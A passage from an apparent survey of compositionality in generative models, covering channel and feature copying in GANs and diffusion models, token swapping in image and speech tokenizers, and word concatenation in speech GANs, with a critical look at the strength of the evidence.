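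The follow-up also measured removal on a larger scale, over 10,000 church images. Switching off the twenty channels that best matched trees reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3%, and walls and windows appeared where the trees had been. The 2020 paper presents this as a strong sign that the generator computes details of the building that the tree then hides. The images alone cannot establish this, because later layers could also have filled the gap with a plausible wall once the tree signal was gone.

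### How much the channel experiments prove

These experiments show causation, because the experimenters change only the chosen channels. One experiment in *GAN Dissection* also had a good control. Bau and colleagues looked at images with visible defects, picked twenty channels by eye that were active in them, and switched those channels off. This lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far generated images are from real ones, from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off twenty random channels, as the control, left it at 43.17.

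The scoring is weaker, because the same segmentation model helps select the channels and then measures their effect, and it makes many mistakes. Its mean IoU on objects is only 23.4%, and it does badly on unrealistic images. For example, it detected "sky" and "ground" in distorted bedrooms from an earlier GAN. An intervention that damages the image can therefore be scored as adding or removing an object. The model also only counts door pixels, which doesn't measure whether a door suits its building. The evidence that doors suit their buildings is a handful of example images.

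The door channels were found by searching for the largest effect, so their success shows that a generator can contain such a group, but not that a typical group of channels has a clear effect. The search also excluded positions where no door could appear, so it did not select for channels that might work in the sky. The 2020 experiments partly address these limits. Bau and colleagues chose the twenty door channels by IoU alone, without looking at their effect, and tested them at every position in 10,000 images. Adding a door to a building was again easy, especially on top of a window, and adding one to trees or sky was nearly impossible. The pattern therefore does not depend on choosing the channels for their effect.

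### Collages through a latent code

Inserting channels changes one kind of object at a time. Chai, Wulff and Isola (2021), in *Using Latent Space Regression to Analyze and Leverage Compositionality in GANs*, combined arbitrary parts of images without labelling or selecting any channels. They kept a GAN's generator fixed and trained an encoder to predict the latent code that would reproduce a given image. During training they hid random regions of the image and marked the missing pixels in the encoder's input, so the encoder learned to predict a code for a complete image from a partial one.

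They then cut parts out of several images, such as a sky, a tree and a building, and pasted them into a rough collage. The parts often did not line up, and there were gaps between them. If x is the collage and m marks which pixels are known, the result is

x′ = G(E(x, m))

The encoder was not trained on collages. Chai and colleagues handled seams by leaving unknown pixels between the parts for the generator, G, to fill. But G redraws the whole image from a single latent code, including the pasted parts, so it can remove a seam by changing the pixels on either side.

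Chai and colleagues assessed this by measuring how much the result differed from the collage, in average pixel difference, and how much realism was lost. A perfect compositional generator would have neither problem, but no generator achieved this. On 200 collages of real church images, methods that searched for the closest reconstruction preserved the parts slightly better but produced less realistic images. The encoder paired with StyleGAN, a later GAN design, produced the most realistic churches but distorted the parts more. Recombining parts through a latent code therefore involves a trade-off between preserving them and making them fit together.

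Combining parts in this way is still more precise than mixing two latent codes. Chai and colleagues tried to give one living room the white windows of another. Averaging the two codes changed the fireplace and the couch more than the collage method did. Across 500 random examples, the collage results were closer to the source images, both in the region meant to change and in the region meant to stay the same.

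They also measured how much replacing one part of a face changes the rest of the image. They replaced the part with the same part from each of 20 other faces and computed how much the pixels outside it varied. They repeated this 100 times. A value of zero would mean that the rest of the image never changed.

| Replaced part | Progressive GAN | StyleGAN |
|---|---|---|
| Nose | 0.030 | 0.065 |
| Mouth | 0.038 | 0.045 |
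| Hair | 0.170 | 0.140 |
| Background | 0.167 | 0.148 |
| Skin | 0.177 | 0.248 |

Small facial features were fairly independent, while changing the skin affected much of the image, especially in StyleGAN. Chai and colleagues suggest that this is because skin shows the lighting, which affects everything else. In cars, replacing a tyre had only a local effect, but changing the colour of a rear door changed the colour of the whole body. A simple rule could describe this context effect, since the panels of a car usually have the same colour. However, these figures describe the encoder and the generator together. If a new nose makes the encoder produce the code for a different face, the spread of the change is weak evidence of how the generator combines parts.

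### Feature tiles side by side

In *TileGAN*, Frühstück, Alhashim and Wonka (2019) combined feature maps to make very large textures, such as satellite landscapes, from a Progressive GAN that produces images of only 512 × 512 pixels. They ran the generator up to an early layer for about 100,000 latent codes and stored the resulting feature maps, usually tiles of 8 × 8 positions. They then laid tiles from different codes side by side in a much larger grid and ran the remaining layers on the whole grid. This works because those layers are convolutional and can run on a grid of any size. Each position becomes 64 × 64 pixels, so a grid of 100 × 100 positions gives an image of 6,400 × 6,400 pixels.

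Seams were the main difficulty, and Frühstück and colleagues reduced them in three ways. First, they cut off the outer positions of each tile, which behaved erratically, probably because the generator pads the edges of its feature maps with zeros. This usually left between 2 × 2 and 4 × 4 positions. Second, they chose the layer at which to join the tiles. Joining at an early layer gives the generator more steps to blend neighbours, but the transition then covers a larger area. Third, they replaced tiles that did not fit. A small guidance image specified roughly what should appear where, and an algorithm searched for tiles that resembled their part of that image and also resembled their neighbours in both appearance and internal features.

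Most boundaries were smooth, but the failures were hard to foresee. Two forest tiles could produce a strip between them in a colour that neither tile contained when generated alone. Two tiles of similar-looking ice could produce a region that looked very different, so similar appearance is not enough to predict how neighbouring tiles will combine. Frühstück and colleagues believe that the ice came from different continents and that the training images showed no transition between the two kinds. When tiles were chosen at random, the boundaries sometimes formed a visible grid, most clearly when the tiles were large.

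The evidence for smooth boundaries is mostly visual. Frühstück and colleagues measured speed and image size (up to about 1.6 billion pixels), but they judged transitions by eye and did not count how many boundaries failed. The method also selects tiles that fit, so its best images show that many tiles have some compatible neighbours. The random tilings are a better guide to how freely tiles combine. Textures are also an easy case because a forest can continue in any direction, whereas the parts of a face have a fixed arrangement.

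### Copying features between images in diffusion models

Copying features is more complicated in a diffusion model because the network runs many times for each image. The experimenter has to choose the denoising steps as well as the layer and the position. Copying also depends on the architecture. Earlier diffusion models mostly use a U-Net, which combines convolutions with attention. Many newer ones are diffusion transformers, which hold one vector for each patch of the image and receive each patch's position separately.

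In *Personalize Anything for Free with Diffusion Transformer*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) copied the vectors of a subject, such as a toy or a dog, from a reference image to a chosen place in a new one. They reversed the generation process to find vectors that would reproduce the reference image. They then replaced the new image's vectors inside a mask with these, but kept the position information of the new place. In the transformers FLUX and HunyuanDiT, the subject appeared at the new place in full detail. The same operation in a U-Net caused blurred edges and artefacts. Feng and colleagues argue that convolutions bind texture and position together, so a copied feature carries traces of its old position. This explanation is plausible, but the two kinds of network differ in many other ways, and the comparison is based on example images.

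A related experiment supports the idea that position matters. Feng and colleagues left the new image's vectors in place and let them attend to the reference vectors, which kept their old positions. Ghostly copies of the subject appeared because the new image's patches attended too strongly to reference patches with the same coordinates. Removing or shifting the old positions eliminated the copies, but also most of the attention to the subject.

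Copying the subject for more steps preserves its appearance better but makes it harder for the rest of the image and the prompt to change it. Feng and colleagues scored the results with CLIP, a network that measures how similar two images are, or how well an image fits a text. Without copying, when the new image could only attend to the reference, similarity to the subject was 0.764. Copying during the first 20% of the steps raised it to 0.882, and copying during the first 30% raised it to 0.920. The match with the text prompt fell from 0.317 without copying to 0.302 and then 0.282.

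Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, came closest to repeating the door experiment in a diffusion model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, and labelled each direction with the objects it tended to accompany. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, they added the directions for an object, such as an apple, in one quarter of the image and subtracted them everywhere else. In the early steps, this moved the object to the chosen quarter. In the middle steps, it no longer controlled the layout, but adding a direction for a style still changed the style. In the final steps, only fine texture changed. This fits Bradley's suggestion that a model settles the layout while the image is still very noisy. It also means that a direction's effect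 at one step does not reliably predict its effect at another. No single strength suited all objects, so Tinaz and colleagues had to scale the added vector to the size of the features already present at each position.

Replacing more of a model's internal state is likely to cause more damage. In an extreme case from *Scaffold Then Internalize* (2026), replacing the entire output of one transformer block with features from a separate image encoder gave an FID of 212.5. The paper attributes the failure to the loss of everything the earlier blocks had computed from the noisy image. *ActErase* (2026) reports that copying activations across whole feature maps often damages unrelated content, so it restricts copying to a mask.

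At the other extreme, Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture*, copied only the 12 channels per layer with the largest average activations, so the selection did not depend on the channels' effects. They generated two images from the same noise with different prompts, then copied these channels from the first image to the second inside a mask around the main subject. The result moved towards the first prompt but kept much of the second image, and the two blended into a coherent scene. In a separate test on five models, setting the largest channels to zero ruined the images, while zeroing an equal number of the smallest had little effect. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because zeroing a channel may be a smaller change if its average is already near zero.

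These few channels may not carry the content of the image. *Massive Activations are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) found that such activations stayed near 150 across 1,000 prompts and depended mainly on the denoising step. Both findings could be right if the content lies in small differences between positions, which an overall size of 150 would not show. But Turri and colleagues also copied the same kind of channels at the positions that hold the text prompt, and copying those could account for part of the shift.

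Activations at text positions can encode a whole scene. In *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (2026), the model FLUX.2 Klein received a picture of a parking garage and an instruction to add a traffic cone. Copying only the activations at the text positions into a new generation that did not receive the picture produced both the cone and the garage. This worked with activations taken after the eighth block, but with activations from later blocks the background was no longer a garage. So a unit's position does not always indicate which part of the image it will change.

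Newer experiments also score their results differently. *One-Step is Enough* (2024) copies features between two images that start from the same noise and have nearly the same prompt, then measures the result's similarity to the desired description and its distance from the unedited image. This avoids dependence on a segmentation model's list of objects, but a damaged image can still get a good similarity score. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) therefore uses a second model to check whether the image is still coherent, with a separate category for recognisable images that show ghosting or smeared patches. Bias in the selection of examples is harder to fix. *DifFRACT* (2026) inspected roughly 2,000 features and kept cases that suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the later intervention succeeded. That removes one source of bias, but a person still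 chose the cases that looked interesting, and an average feature may behave less clearly.

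## Swapping tokens between images and between recordings

Tokens are convenient for recombination experiments because they are already separate. An experimenter who copies part of a feature map has to choose a layer, some channels and a region, but swapping a token only requires replacing an entry in a list and running the decoder again. The effect depends on how the tokenizer distributes the image over its tokens.

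### Tokens for patches and tokens for whole images

In a grid tokenizer with 16 × 16 tokens, an image of 256 × 256 pixels has one token for each patch of 16 × 16 pixels. No single token can carry a property of the whole picture, such as its lighting, so darkening the scene requires changing most of the 256 tokens.

In *Concept-Centric Token Interpretation for Vector-Quantized Generative Models*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) used a method called CORTEX and found that kinds of object are also spread over many tokens. They trained a classifier to recognise an image's class from its grid of tokens, and used it to rank the tokens by importance. For each class they kept the 100 codebook entries that most often ranked among an image's top twenty tokens. Covering the patches where these entries occurred, about 42 per image, lowered the accuracy of a standard image classifier from 56.1% to 9.5%.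 To turn one species of bird into another, they searched for a new combination of tokens across the whole head region. Both results suggest that a concept in a grid depends on a combination of tokens, although covering patches hides pixels and does not test how the decoder combines tokens.

One-dimensional tokenizers don't arrange an image's tokens in a grid. The best-known is TiTok, from *An Image is Worth 32 Tokens for Reconstruction and Generation* (2024), which can represent an image with 32 tokens where earlier methods used 256 or 1,024. Its encoder cuts the image into patches, adds 32 learned vectors, and passes everything through layers in which each vector can attend to all the others. It then keeps only the 32 vectors and replaces each with an entry from a codebook, which has 4,096 entries in the 32-token version. The decoder fills a grid of patches from these 32 tokens and turns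 the grid into pixels. Each token can therefore depend on the whole image, and the encoder isn't required to give the same dog the same tokens in two different pictures.

Choosing one of 4,096 entries takes 12 bits, so the whole image fits into 384 bits, or 48 bytes. The decoder has to supply most of the detail. Such a decoder can turn many lists of tokens into plausible pictures, including lists that didn't come from encoding an image.

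### Copying one token

Lao Beyer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Highly Compressed Tokenizer Can Generate Without Training*, asked whether each of TiTok's 32 positions has its own role. They divided the 50,000 or so validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into groups such as blurred and sharp, using CLIP to match images to descriptions. For each group j and position k, they computed μ_j^(k), the average of the codebook vectors at that position. The importance of position k for this division is

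g^(k) = ‖Var_j(μ_j^(k))‖₂

that is, the variance of the averages across groups, computed for each entry of the vector and combined into one number by taking the length. Suppose the vectors have two entries. If the average at one position is (1, 0) for blurred images and (3, 0) for sharp ones, the variances are 2 and 0, and the score is 2. If the averages at another position are (2, 1) and (2, 1.2), the score is only 0.02.

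For several such divisions, a few positions had high scores and most had low ones. As a check, Lao Beyer and colleagues tried to predict an image's ImageNet class from one token at a time. The predictions were poor at every position, but better at positions that scored highly for class. They also removed positions one by one from a classifier that used all 32. Positions 4, 11 and 12 were among the four most important whether the classifier used the codebook entries or the encoder's internal features. So even in a one-dimensional tokenizer, information about the kind of object in the picture is spread over several tokens.

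A high score shows only a correlation, so they also tested the effect of replacing tokens. At a given position, they tried all 4,096 codebook entries and chose the one that changed the pixels most. Many of the resulting images were still valid, and most of the changes affected the attribute that the score had linked to that position. This is a demanding test because the search picks an extreme replacement.

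They then copied the token at one position from a reference image into a target image and left the other 31 tokens unchanged. Background blur, lighting and sharpness transferred accurately to essentially any target. The reference could be unrelated to the target, or even an artificial image blurred to the desired degree. Pose and direction of gaze transferred only sometimes, and the published examples include a failure. These are judgements from example images, since Lao Beyer and colleagues did not report how often each kind of transfer worked.

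The results may not hold for other tokenizers. In a version of TiTok with continuous tokens, positions had less distinct roles. Nobody trained the codebook version to give positions distinct roles, so the roles seem to be a by-product of heavy compression and the codebook.

Changing several tokens together can do more than copying one. Lao Beyer and colleagues used gradient descent to adjust all 32 tokens until the image matched a text description. This could change the main animal's species, or move the animal to a new background while keeping its pose. So the tokens, like van Gelder's Gödel numbers, can contain information that is editable, but not by swapping a single piece.

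### Training on mixtures

Ordinary training shows a decoder only the tokens of complete images. It leaves open what the decoder should do with half the tokens of a dog and half those of a zebra. Zhao and colleagues built a tokenizer, CompTok, that also trains on such mixtures. It represents an image as 256 tokens of 16 numbers each, without a codebook, and uses a diffusion model as the decoder. Given images A and B, training replaces some of A's tokens with the tokens at the same positions in B:

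z^(A←B) = (z₁^A, z₂^B, z₃^A, …, z_K^B)

There is no correct image to compare the result of a swap with, so CompTok adds three losses to the usual image reconstruction loss.

With the first loss, a recognition network Q has to recover every token from the decoded image x̂:

L_MI = −Σ_k E[log Q(z_k | x̂)]

If the decoder ignores the 17th token, the image contains no trace of it, so Q can do no better than chance and the loss stays high. The second loss applies the same formula to mixtures, so every token in the mixture, whether from A or B, must leave a recognisable trace in the image. The third is a realism loss from a GAN-style discriminator that compares noisy versions of real and decoded images. Where a correct image exists, this loss also penalises the decoded image's distance from it.

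Training a decoder for both recognition and realism prevents two shortcuts. With realism alone, the decoder could discard any token that does not fit, and with recognition alone, it could write the token values into the picture as an unnatural pattern.

Together, the losses come close to van Gelder's functional compositionality, because the tokens have to be recoverable from the image. But the losses do not require a token to have the same effect in every image. A token could appear as stripes on a dog in one image and as a fence in a street in another, as long as Q can recover it from both.

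### Two measures of the token space

Zhao and colleagues also propose two measures that one can compute without training a generator. Average information gain (AvgIG) tests how strongly the decoder responds to its tokens. It starts with random tokens and improves them by gradient descent until the decoder D reproduces a chosen image x as well as possible:

z^(t+1) = z^t − η ∇_z ½‖D(z^t) − x‖²

The gain at each step is

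ΔI_t = (N/2) log₂(MSE_t / MSE_(t+1))

where N is the number of pixels and MSE_t is the average squared error at step t. AvgIG is the mean gain over 100 steps and many images. A low value suggests that changing the tokens has little effect on the picture.

The errors at intermediate steps cancel when one adds up the logarithms, so for each image the mean over T steps is

(N/2T) log₂(MSE₀ / MSE_T)

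The measure therefore depends only on the first and last errors, so it doesn't show how much progress each step makes. For a 256 × 256 pixel image, halving the error in 100 steps would give about 328 bits per step. The published values for ImageNet are between 0.17 and 0.43, so they are presumably on a different scale and are useful mainly for comparing tokenizers.

Mode connectivity (MC) tests whether images stay realistic on the way from one image's tokens to another's. It follows the straight line

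γ(t) = (1 − t)z^A + t·z^B

decodes the points along it, and scores each image with a realism loss, where lower is better. If L_ref is the lower loss of the two end images and L_max is the highest loss anywhere on the line,

MC = L_ref / (L_max + δ)

with a small δ that prevents division by zero. If the end images have losses of 0.6 and 0.8 and the worst image between them has 1.2, MC is 0.5. Even if no image on the line were worse than the ends, MC would be only 0.75, because the higher end counts as part of the line. The measure thus also penalises pairs in which one image is simply less realistic than the other.

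The table shows Zhao and colleagues' results when they left out one loss at a time. Generation error (gFID) is the FID of images from a separate generator trained to produce the tokens, and lower is better.

| Version of CompTok | AvgIG | MC | gFID |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three losses | 0.43 | 0.74 | 1.60 |
| Without recognition on ordinary images | 0.21 | 0.71 | 2.45 |
| Without recognition on mixtures (the swap loss) | 0.29 | 0.62 | 2.68 |
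| Without the realism loss | 0.40 | 0.67 | 2.71 |

Without the swap loss, connectivity drops more than in any other version. Removing any of the three losses raises gFID by roughly one point, so the effect on generation is less specific to the swap loss. Each row gives a single value, without the variation between training runs.

### Straight lines and swaps

Testing connectivity is a poor substitute for testing swaps. A point on the straight line between A and B mixes every token in the same proportion, while a swap takes some tokens entirely from A and the rest entirely from B. With any number of tokens, the midpoint of the line is as far from every swapped set as it is from A and B. For example, if A = (0, 0) and B = (1, 1) are sets of two one-number tokens, the swapped sets are (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the midpoint (½, ½) is about 0.71 away from all four points. Zhao and colleagues argue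 that training on swaps should also improve the line, on the assumption that every point on it lies close to some swapped set. These distances don't support that argument, though improvements at the swapped sets may still spread to the line.

The choice of images also makes the test easier. Each image is paired with the most similar image of its own class and the most similar one of another class, as measured by CLIP. A line between two similar dogs is weak evidence about inserting part of a zebra into a dog. The realism loss comes from the same adversarial model that CompTok was trained against, so it may favour CompTok.

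Scores for other tokenizers support the same conclusion. TiTok-S-128, a version of TiTok with 128 tokens, was not trained on swaps but has an MC of 0.75, slightly above CompTok's 0.74, so high connectivity doesn't require that training. At least some useful swaps also work without high connectivity. Lao Beyer and colleagues successfully copied blur and lighting with TiTok-L-32, which has an MC of only 0.62, the same as CompTok without its swap loss.

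The straight line between codes may matter more for generation. *Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID* (2026) found that the quality of images decoded from points between neighbouring codes correlates strongly with the quality of generated images. The usual explanation is that a diffusion model tends to produce codes that lie between those of its training images. Beißwenger, Dihlmann and Lensch (2026), in *Image Tokenizers Should Be Trained Between Images*, point out that CompTok trains on swaps of real token values, not on the line it measures.

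They instead took MAETok, a one-dimensional tokenizer that decoded midpoints as two images laid over each other, and trained it on the line. Realism alone was not enough, because the decoder could simply reproduce one of the two images. They therefore added the penalty

(d_A / (d_A + d_B) − α)²

where α is the proportion of B in the mixture, and d_A and d_B are the distances of the result from the two reconstructed images. At α = ½ the result has to be equally far from both. This is a small step towards a rule of combination, since it fixes in advance how much each image contributes, though not what it contributes. With this and other changes to the training, the FID of midpoints between neighbouring codes fell from 14.42 to 4.30.

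CompTok's evidence on swaps is a set of example images. Zhao and colleagues moved more and more tokens from image B into image A. A dog gained a zebra's stripes and an apple took on the appearance of a crowd, while the layout of A stayed coherent. Other tokenizers produced smeared or broken mixtures from the same pairs. These images suggest that CompTok's decoder can turn mixed tokens into coherent images. But nobody scored a larger sample or predicted beforehand that the zebra's stripes would transfer and its outline would not, so the claim that swaps have predictable effects remains largely untested.

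### Exchanging slots between recordings

Some of these effects are easier to measure in speech, because software can estimate how similar two voices are and transcribe the words. *Exploring Token-Space Manipulation in Latent Audio Tokenizers* (Paissan, Della Libera and colleagues, 2026) applies TiTok's design to speech in a model called LATTE (Latent Audio Tokenizer for Token-space Editing). Most speech tokenizers produce tokens for short stretches of time, so the sound of a voice is spread over all of them. LATTE adds a new stage between the unchanged encoder and decoder of one such tokenizer, FocalCodec. This stage turns five seconds of speech into 250 slots with no fixed place in time, each holding one of 8,192 codes. FocalCodec uses the same number of bits per second, so any difference between the two comes from how the information is arranged, not from stronger compression.

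To find the slots that matter for a property, Paissan and colleagues divided recordings into J groups, for example one per speaker, and averaged the code vectors in each slot ℓ for each group. The slot's score is

g_ℓ = σ_max(X_ℓ)² / (J − 1)

where each row of the matrix X_ℓ is one group's average minus the average over all groups, and σ_max is the matrix's largest singular value. The score is the variance of the group averages along the direction in which they vary most. If each code were a single number, it would be the ordinary variance that Lao Beyer and colleagues use.

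They then ranked the slots by score and swapped the fewest whose scores added up to a chosen share of the total. For speaker identity, the top five of the 250 slots made up 10% of the total. If all slots had equal scores, reaching 10% would take 25.

In the main test, LATTE encoded recordings of two people reading the same sentence, and the experimenters copied slots from the target speaker's recording into the source recording. The table shows how similar the edited recording is to the target speaker, on a scale where the target's own recording scores 100. It also shows the word difference, which is the percentage by which automatic transcripts of the reference and the edited recording differ.

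| Slots copied | Similarity to target | Word difference |
|---|---|---|
| 3 most important | 89.5 | 11.2 |
| 5 most important | 90.0 | 12.3 |
| 5 random | 67.8 | 16.3 |
| 5 least important | 68.1 | 12.0 |

These controls make the result much stronger evidence than a collection of examples. Swapping the same number of slots has a very different effect depending on which slots are swapped, so the voice depends heavily on a few known positions. But the slots' contributions do not simply add up. Three slots account for nearly the whole effect, and two more raise similarity by only half a point. The slots may carry overlapping information, or the similarity score may be close to its limit.

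Both speakers read the same sentence in every version of the test, so the shared sentence cannot explain the gap between important and random slots. But it makes the figures for words hard to interpret. If a slot carried part of a word as well as part of the voice, copying it from someone reading the same sentence would leave the word in place, while copying it from someone saying something else might change the word. The two recordings also have similar sounds in a similar order, which may help the decoder combine their slots. The test therefore shows that copying slots can transfer a voice between recordings of the same sentence, but not how well this works when the sentences differ.

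### Removing noise with someone else's recording

The denoising test is more informative on this point. Paissan and colleagues found the slots most related to background noise and replaced them with slots from a clean recording, generally of another speaker saying something else. If the noise slots also carried many of the words, the replacement should have damaged the sentence.

Exchanging slots made the words clearer. On VoiceBank, a collection of noisy speech, the word difference was 16.3% when LATTE encoded and decoded the recordings without exchanging any slots. Replacing slots that accounted for 2% of the total noise score lowered it to 11.2%, and replacing slots that accounted for 10% lowered it to 9.5%. Estimated sound quality also rose, from 3.29 to 3.58 on a five-point scale. Similarity to the original speaker fell only slightly, from 91.6 to 90.4.

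On a second collection, Libri1Mix, the larger exchange had more side effects. The word difference fell from 39.1% to 30.8% with the smaller exchange, but only to 35.1% with the larger one. Speaker similarity fell from 91.5 to 89.1 with the smaller exchange and to 86.3 with the larger one. The larger exchange probably includes slots that carry some of the voice and words as well as the noise.

The published denoising results include no control with random slots, so some of the improvement in sound quality might come from inserting any part of a clean recording. This is less likely to explain the clearer words, since random slots from a different sentence should tend to make the words worse. The baseline is also rather weak, because LATTE itself loses words. On VoiceBank, the unmodified FocalCodec had a word difference of only 8.1% without any swapping.

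Some slots are important for more than one property. Paissan and colleagues measured the overlap between the most important slots for different properties, and the counts here are calculated from their figures. Speaker identity and accent shared four of their top five slots, so swapping the main speaker slots also swaps most of the main accent slots. This is unsurprising because each speaker in the dataset has one accent. The slot rankings for white noise and recorded background noise were similar overall, with a correlation of 0.735, but they shared only one of their top five slots. Which slots are labelled "noise slots" can therefore depend on the noise used to find them.

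A tokenizer can also be designed to separate out the voice. *21Codec* (2026) gives the decoder a speaker embedding, a vector that represents the voice, alongside the speech tokens. When the embedding came from another speaker, the output's similarity to that speaker was 0.763, compared with 0.869 when it came from a different recording of the original speaker. Similarity to the original speaker fell to 0.283, but two different people normally score only 0.191, so a trace of the old voice apparently remained. These scores are on a different scale from LATTE's. The comparison with the original speaker is useful because similarity to the target alone, which is what the LATTE test reports, cannot show how much of the source voice is left.

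### Why global properties transfer better

Blur, lighting, sharpness, background noise and a speaker's voice transferred fairly well. These properties apply to a whole image or recording and combine with its content in a simple way. The same operation blurs a picture of a boat or a dog, so a token for blur can have much the same effect in both. A pose, however, has to fit a particular body. "Lying down" requires different pixels for a dog than for a person, and it doesn't apply to a boat. The stripes on CompTok's dog are also consistent with this, since a texture can cover many shapes.

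There is less evidence about structured properties. Lao Beyer and colleagues report failures with pose, but the CompTok examples do not test pose systematically, and nobody tried using LATTE to move a single word between recordings.

Scores based on group averages can also miss a property that follows a rule. Suppose a token is either +1 or −1. At +1, dogs face left and cats face right, and at −1 the directions are reversed. In a collection with equally many dogs and cats facing each way, the token averages zero for both left-facing and right-facing animals, so its importance score for direction is zero even though it determines which way every animal faces. Copying it from one dog to another would always transfer the direction, but copying it from a dog to a cat would produce the opposite direction. Anyone who did not know the rule would conclude that direction transfers only sometimes.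 This could in principle explain the failures with pose, and a test that recorded success separately for each kind of animal could detect it.

Tokens may also mix information about different objects. *COMiT* (2026) trained a small network to recognise the objects in pictures from their tokens, then tested it on pairs of objects that had not appeared together in training. Accuracy was between 6% and 13% with tokens from three versions of TiTok, and 45% with those from the best version of COMiT, a tokenizer that builds up its tokens by looking at one part of the image after another. But the same kind of network also did badly with TiTok's tokens on ordinary classification, with 17% to 19% accuracy against 86% for COMiT. The low scores on new pairs may therefore mean that TiTok's tokens make objects hard to recognise in general, not that new combinations are especially difficult.

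## Speech generators that join words learned separately

Beguš, Lu and Wang (2023), in *Basic syntax from speech*, studied how whole words combine in an older kind of sound generator, a GAN. They trained it on single-word recordings and found that some settings of its latent code produce two or even three words in a row, which they call spontaneous concatenation. Their main interest is how syntax could have evolved, but the experiments also bear on predictable composition, because entries of the code come to represent words and researchers can set several entries at once.

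### How a code comes to stand for a word

*CiwGAN and fiwGAN* (Beguš, 2020) introduced the design, which adds a third network, the Q-network, to the usual generator and discriminator. The generator receives 100 numbers and produces about one second of sound. In a model for five words, 95 of these numbers are random, and the other five form a code with a single 1, such as [1, 0, 0, 0, 0]. The Q-network receives only the generated sound and has to recover the code. Training adjusts both the generator and the Q-network so that the code is recovered more accurately.

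The networks get no labels showing which code belongs to which word. The generator could use the code for some other property of the sound, but most other properties would be harder for the Q-network to recover. With five codes and recordings of five words, giving each word its own code works best. CompTok's recognition network puts similar pressure on image tokens.

To find out which word an entry stands for, Beguš sets it to a value beyond the 0 and 1 used in training. In the generator's first layer, each of the 100 input numbers multiplies its own map of weights, and the layer adds up the results, so a larger entry outweighs the random numbers. With the last entry at 2 and the others at 0, Beguš got "rag" in 98 of 100 outputs. The code [2, 0, 0, 0, 0] gave "suit" in 72 of 100, and Beguš and colleagues later got "suit" in 9 of 10 outputs with [5, 0, 0, 0, 0]. Extreme values make it easy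 to tell which word a code stands for, but they show how the generator behaves on inputs outside its training range.

### Five models and a control for silence

The recordings come from TIMIT, a collection of American English speech by more than 600 people, already divided into words. Beguš and colleagues compared five models, taking the first two from the 2020 paper and training the other three themselves.

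| Model | Words | Recordings per word | Length | Position of silence | Words per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | about 600 | 1 second | after the word | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | about 600 | 1 second | after the word | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 2 seconds | random | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | about 600 | 2 seconds | random | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 seconds | random | 1 or 2 |

Random silence allows a trivial explanation for joined words. A model that has learned to put silence on both sides of a word might, given an unusual code, swap silence and speech, which would turn one word between two silences into two stretches of speech. In Models 1 and 2, silence only follows the word, so there is no leading silence to swap. This control does not rule out that the code turns the silence after the word into speech, which is the kind of mechanism Beguš and colleagues propose.

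### How often words join

Negative code values produced joined words most reliably. In Model 1, [0, −2, −2, −2, 0] gave "suit year" in 8 of 10 outputs, and [−3, −2, −3, −2, 2] gave "rag year" in 8 of 10. In Model 3, [−50, −50, −50, 0, 0] gave "greasy under" in all 10 outputs. Model 4 produced "box under water" with [−3, −1, −1, −1, −1], but in only 2 of 10 outputs.

Since these are selected examples, Beguš and colleagues also tested codes systematically. For Model 3, they tried every combination of −6, −3, 0, 3 and 6 across the five entries, each with ten sets of random numbers, which gave 31,250 outputs. A similar test of Model 4, with values from −4 to 4, gave 168,070. They counted the words with Whisper, a speech recognition model, after training it further on 400 outputs they had transcribed themselves. In both models, codes with a lower sum produced several words more often. They estimate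 that lowering the sum by 10 multiplies the odds of several words by about 2.5 in Model 3 and by about 4 in Model 4.

Joined words are also common in absolute terms. To check Whisper, Beguš and colleagues listened to 100 random outputs from a two-second model and counted 57 with one word, 36 with two and 7 with three. Whisper correctly classified 87 of the outputs as having one word or several. Ten of its 13 errors were single words that it counted as several, so it probably overcounts joined words slightly. It is much less accurate at identifying the words (about 54% under a strict criterion), which weakens the finding that all five words occur in both first and second position.

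Another possible cause is that training usually combines the effects of many recordings in a single update, which might blend words together. Beguš and colleagues trained a version of Model 4 on one recording at a time. All ten outputs they generated with every entry at −1 still contained at least two words, although the sound was too poor to identify them.

The discriminator could easily learn to reject two words in a row, since no real recording contains them. But it never received an output from a negative code during training, so nothing discouraged the generator from joining words for those codes. Only 50 of Model 4's 168,070 outputs used a code from training, so the results mainly describe how the generator extrapolates. Joined words also occur with some positive codes, which Beguš and colleagues attribute to GANs learning by producing new sounds instead of reproducing recordings. They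 did not test this explanation by comparing GANs with other kinds of generator.

The effect appears in four models with different words and settings, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run, but there seems to be no independent replication. *Deciphering Assamese Vowel Harmony with Featural InfoWaveGAN* (2024) and *Unsupervised Learning and Representation of Mandarin Tonal Categories by a Generative CNN* (2025) use the same family of models to study other sound patterns.

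### The pair that training left out

To test a more specific prediction, Model 5 was trained on "greasy", "suit" and "water" alone, and on "water" before or after each of the other two. "Suit" and "greasy" never occurred together in training. With the code [15, 0, 0], the model still produced "greasy suit" in 17 of 20 outputs. Across a grid of 1,331 codes, the withheld pair was most frequent around [−10, 0, 0].

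So the generator can join familiar words in a new pair, much as some image models can draw combinations withheld from training. But the test withheld only one pair, and each word had already occurred in both positions. Because there was only one recording of each word, the generator could also reuse almost the same two pieces of sound every time, whereas a model trained on hundreds of voices would have to give both words the same voice.

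The code for the pair also does not combine a code for "greasy" with a code for "suit". Beguš and colleagues found it by trying codes and listening to the results, and nobody could have predicted it from the codes for the single words.

### From joined words to composed codes

Beguš and colleagues use a scale that separates these cases. An output is concatenated if it contains two words that can also occur alone. Concatenation is semi-compositional if, for at least some pairs, the codes for the single words predictably produce the pair. It is fully compositional if this works for all words. On this scale, "greasy suit" in Model 5 is only concatenated.

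Models 1 and 2 reach the middle level. In Model 1, the vector [0, −10, −10, 0, 0] produced a faint, unclear word followed by "year". Raising the first entry, which stands for "suit", to 5 produced a clear "suit year" in all five outputs. Raising the entry for "rag" produced "rag year".

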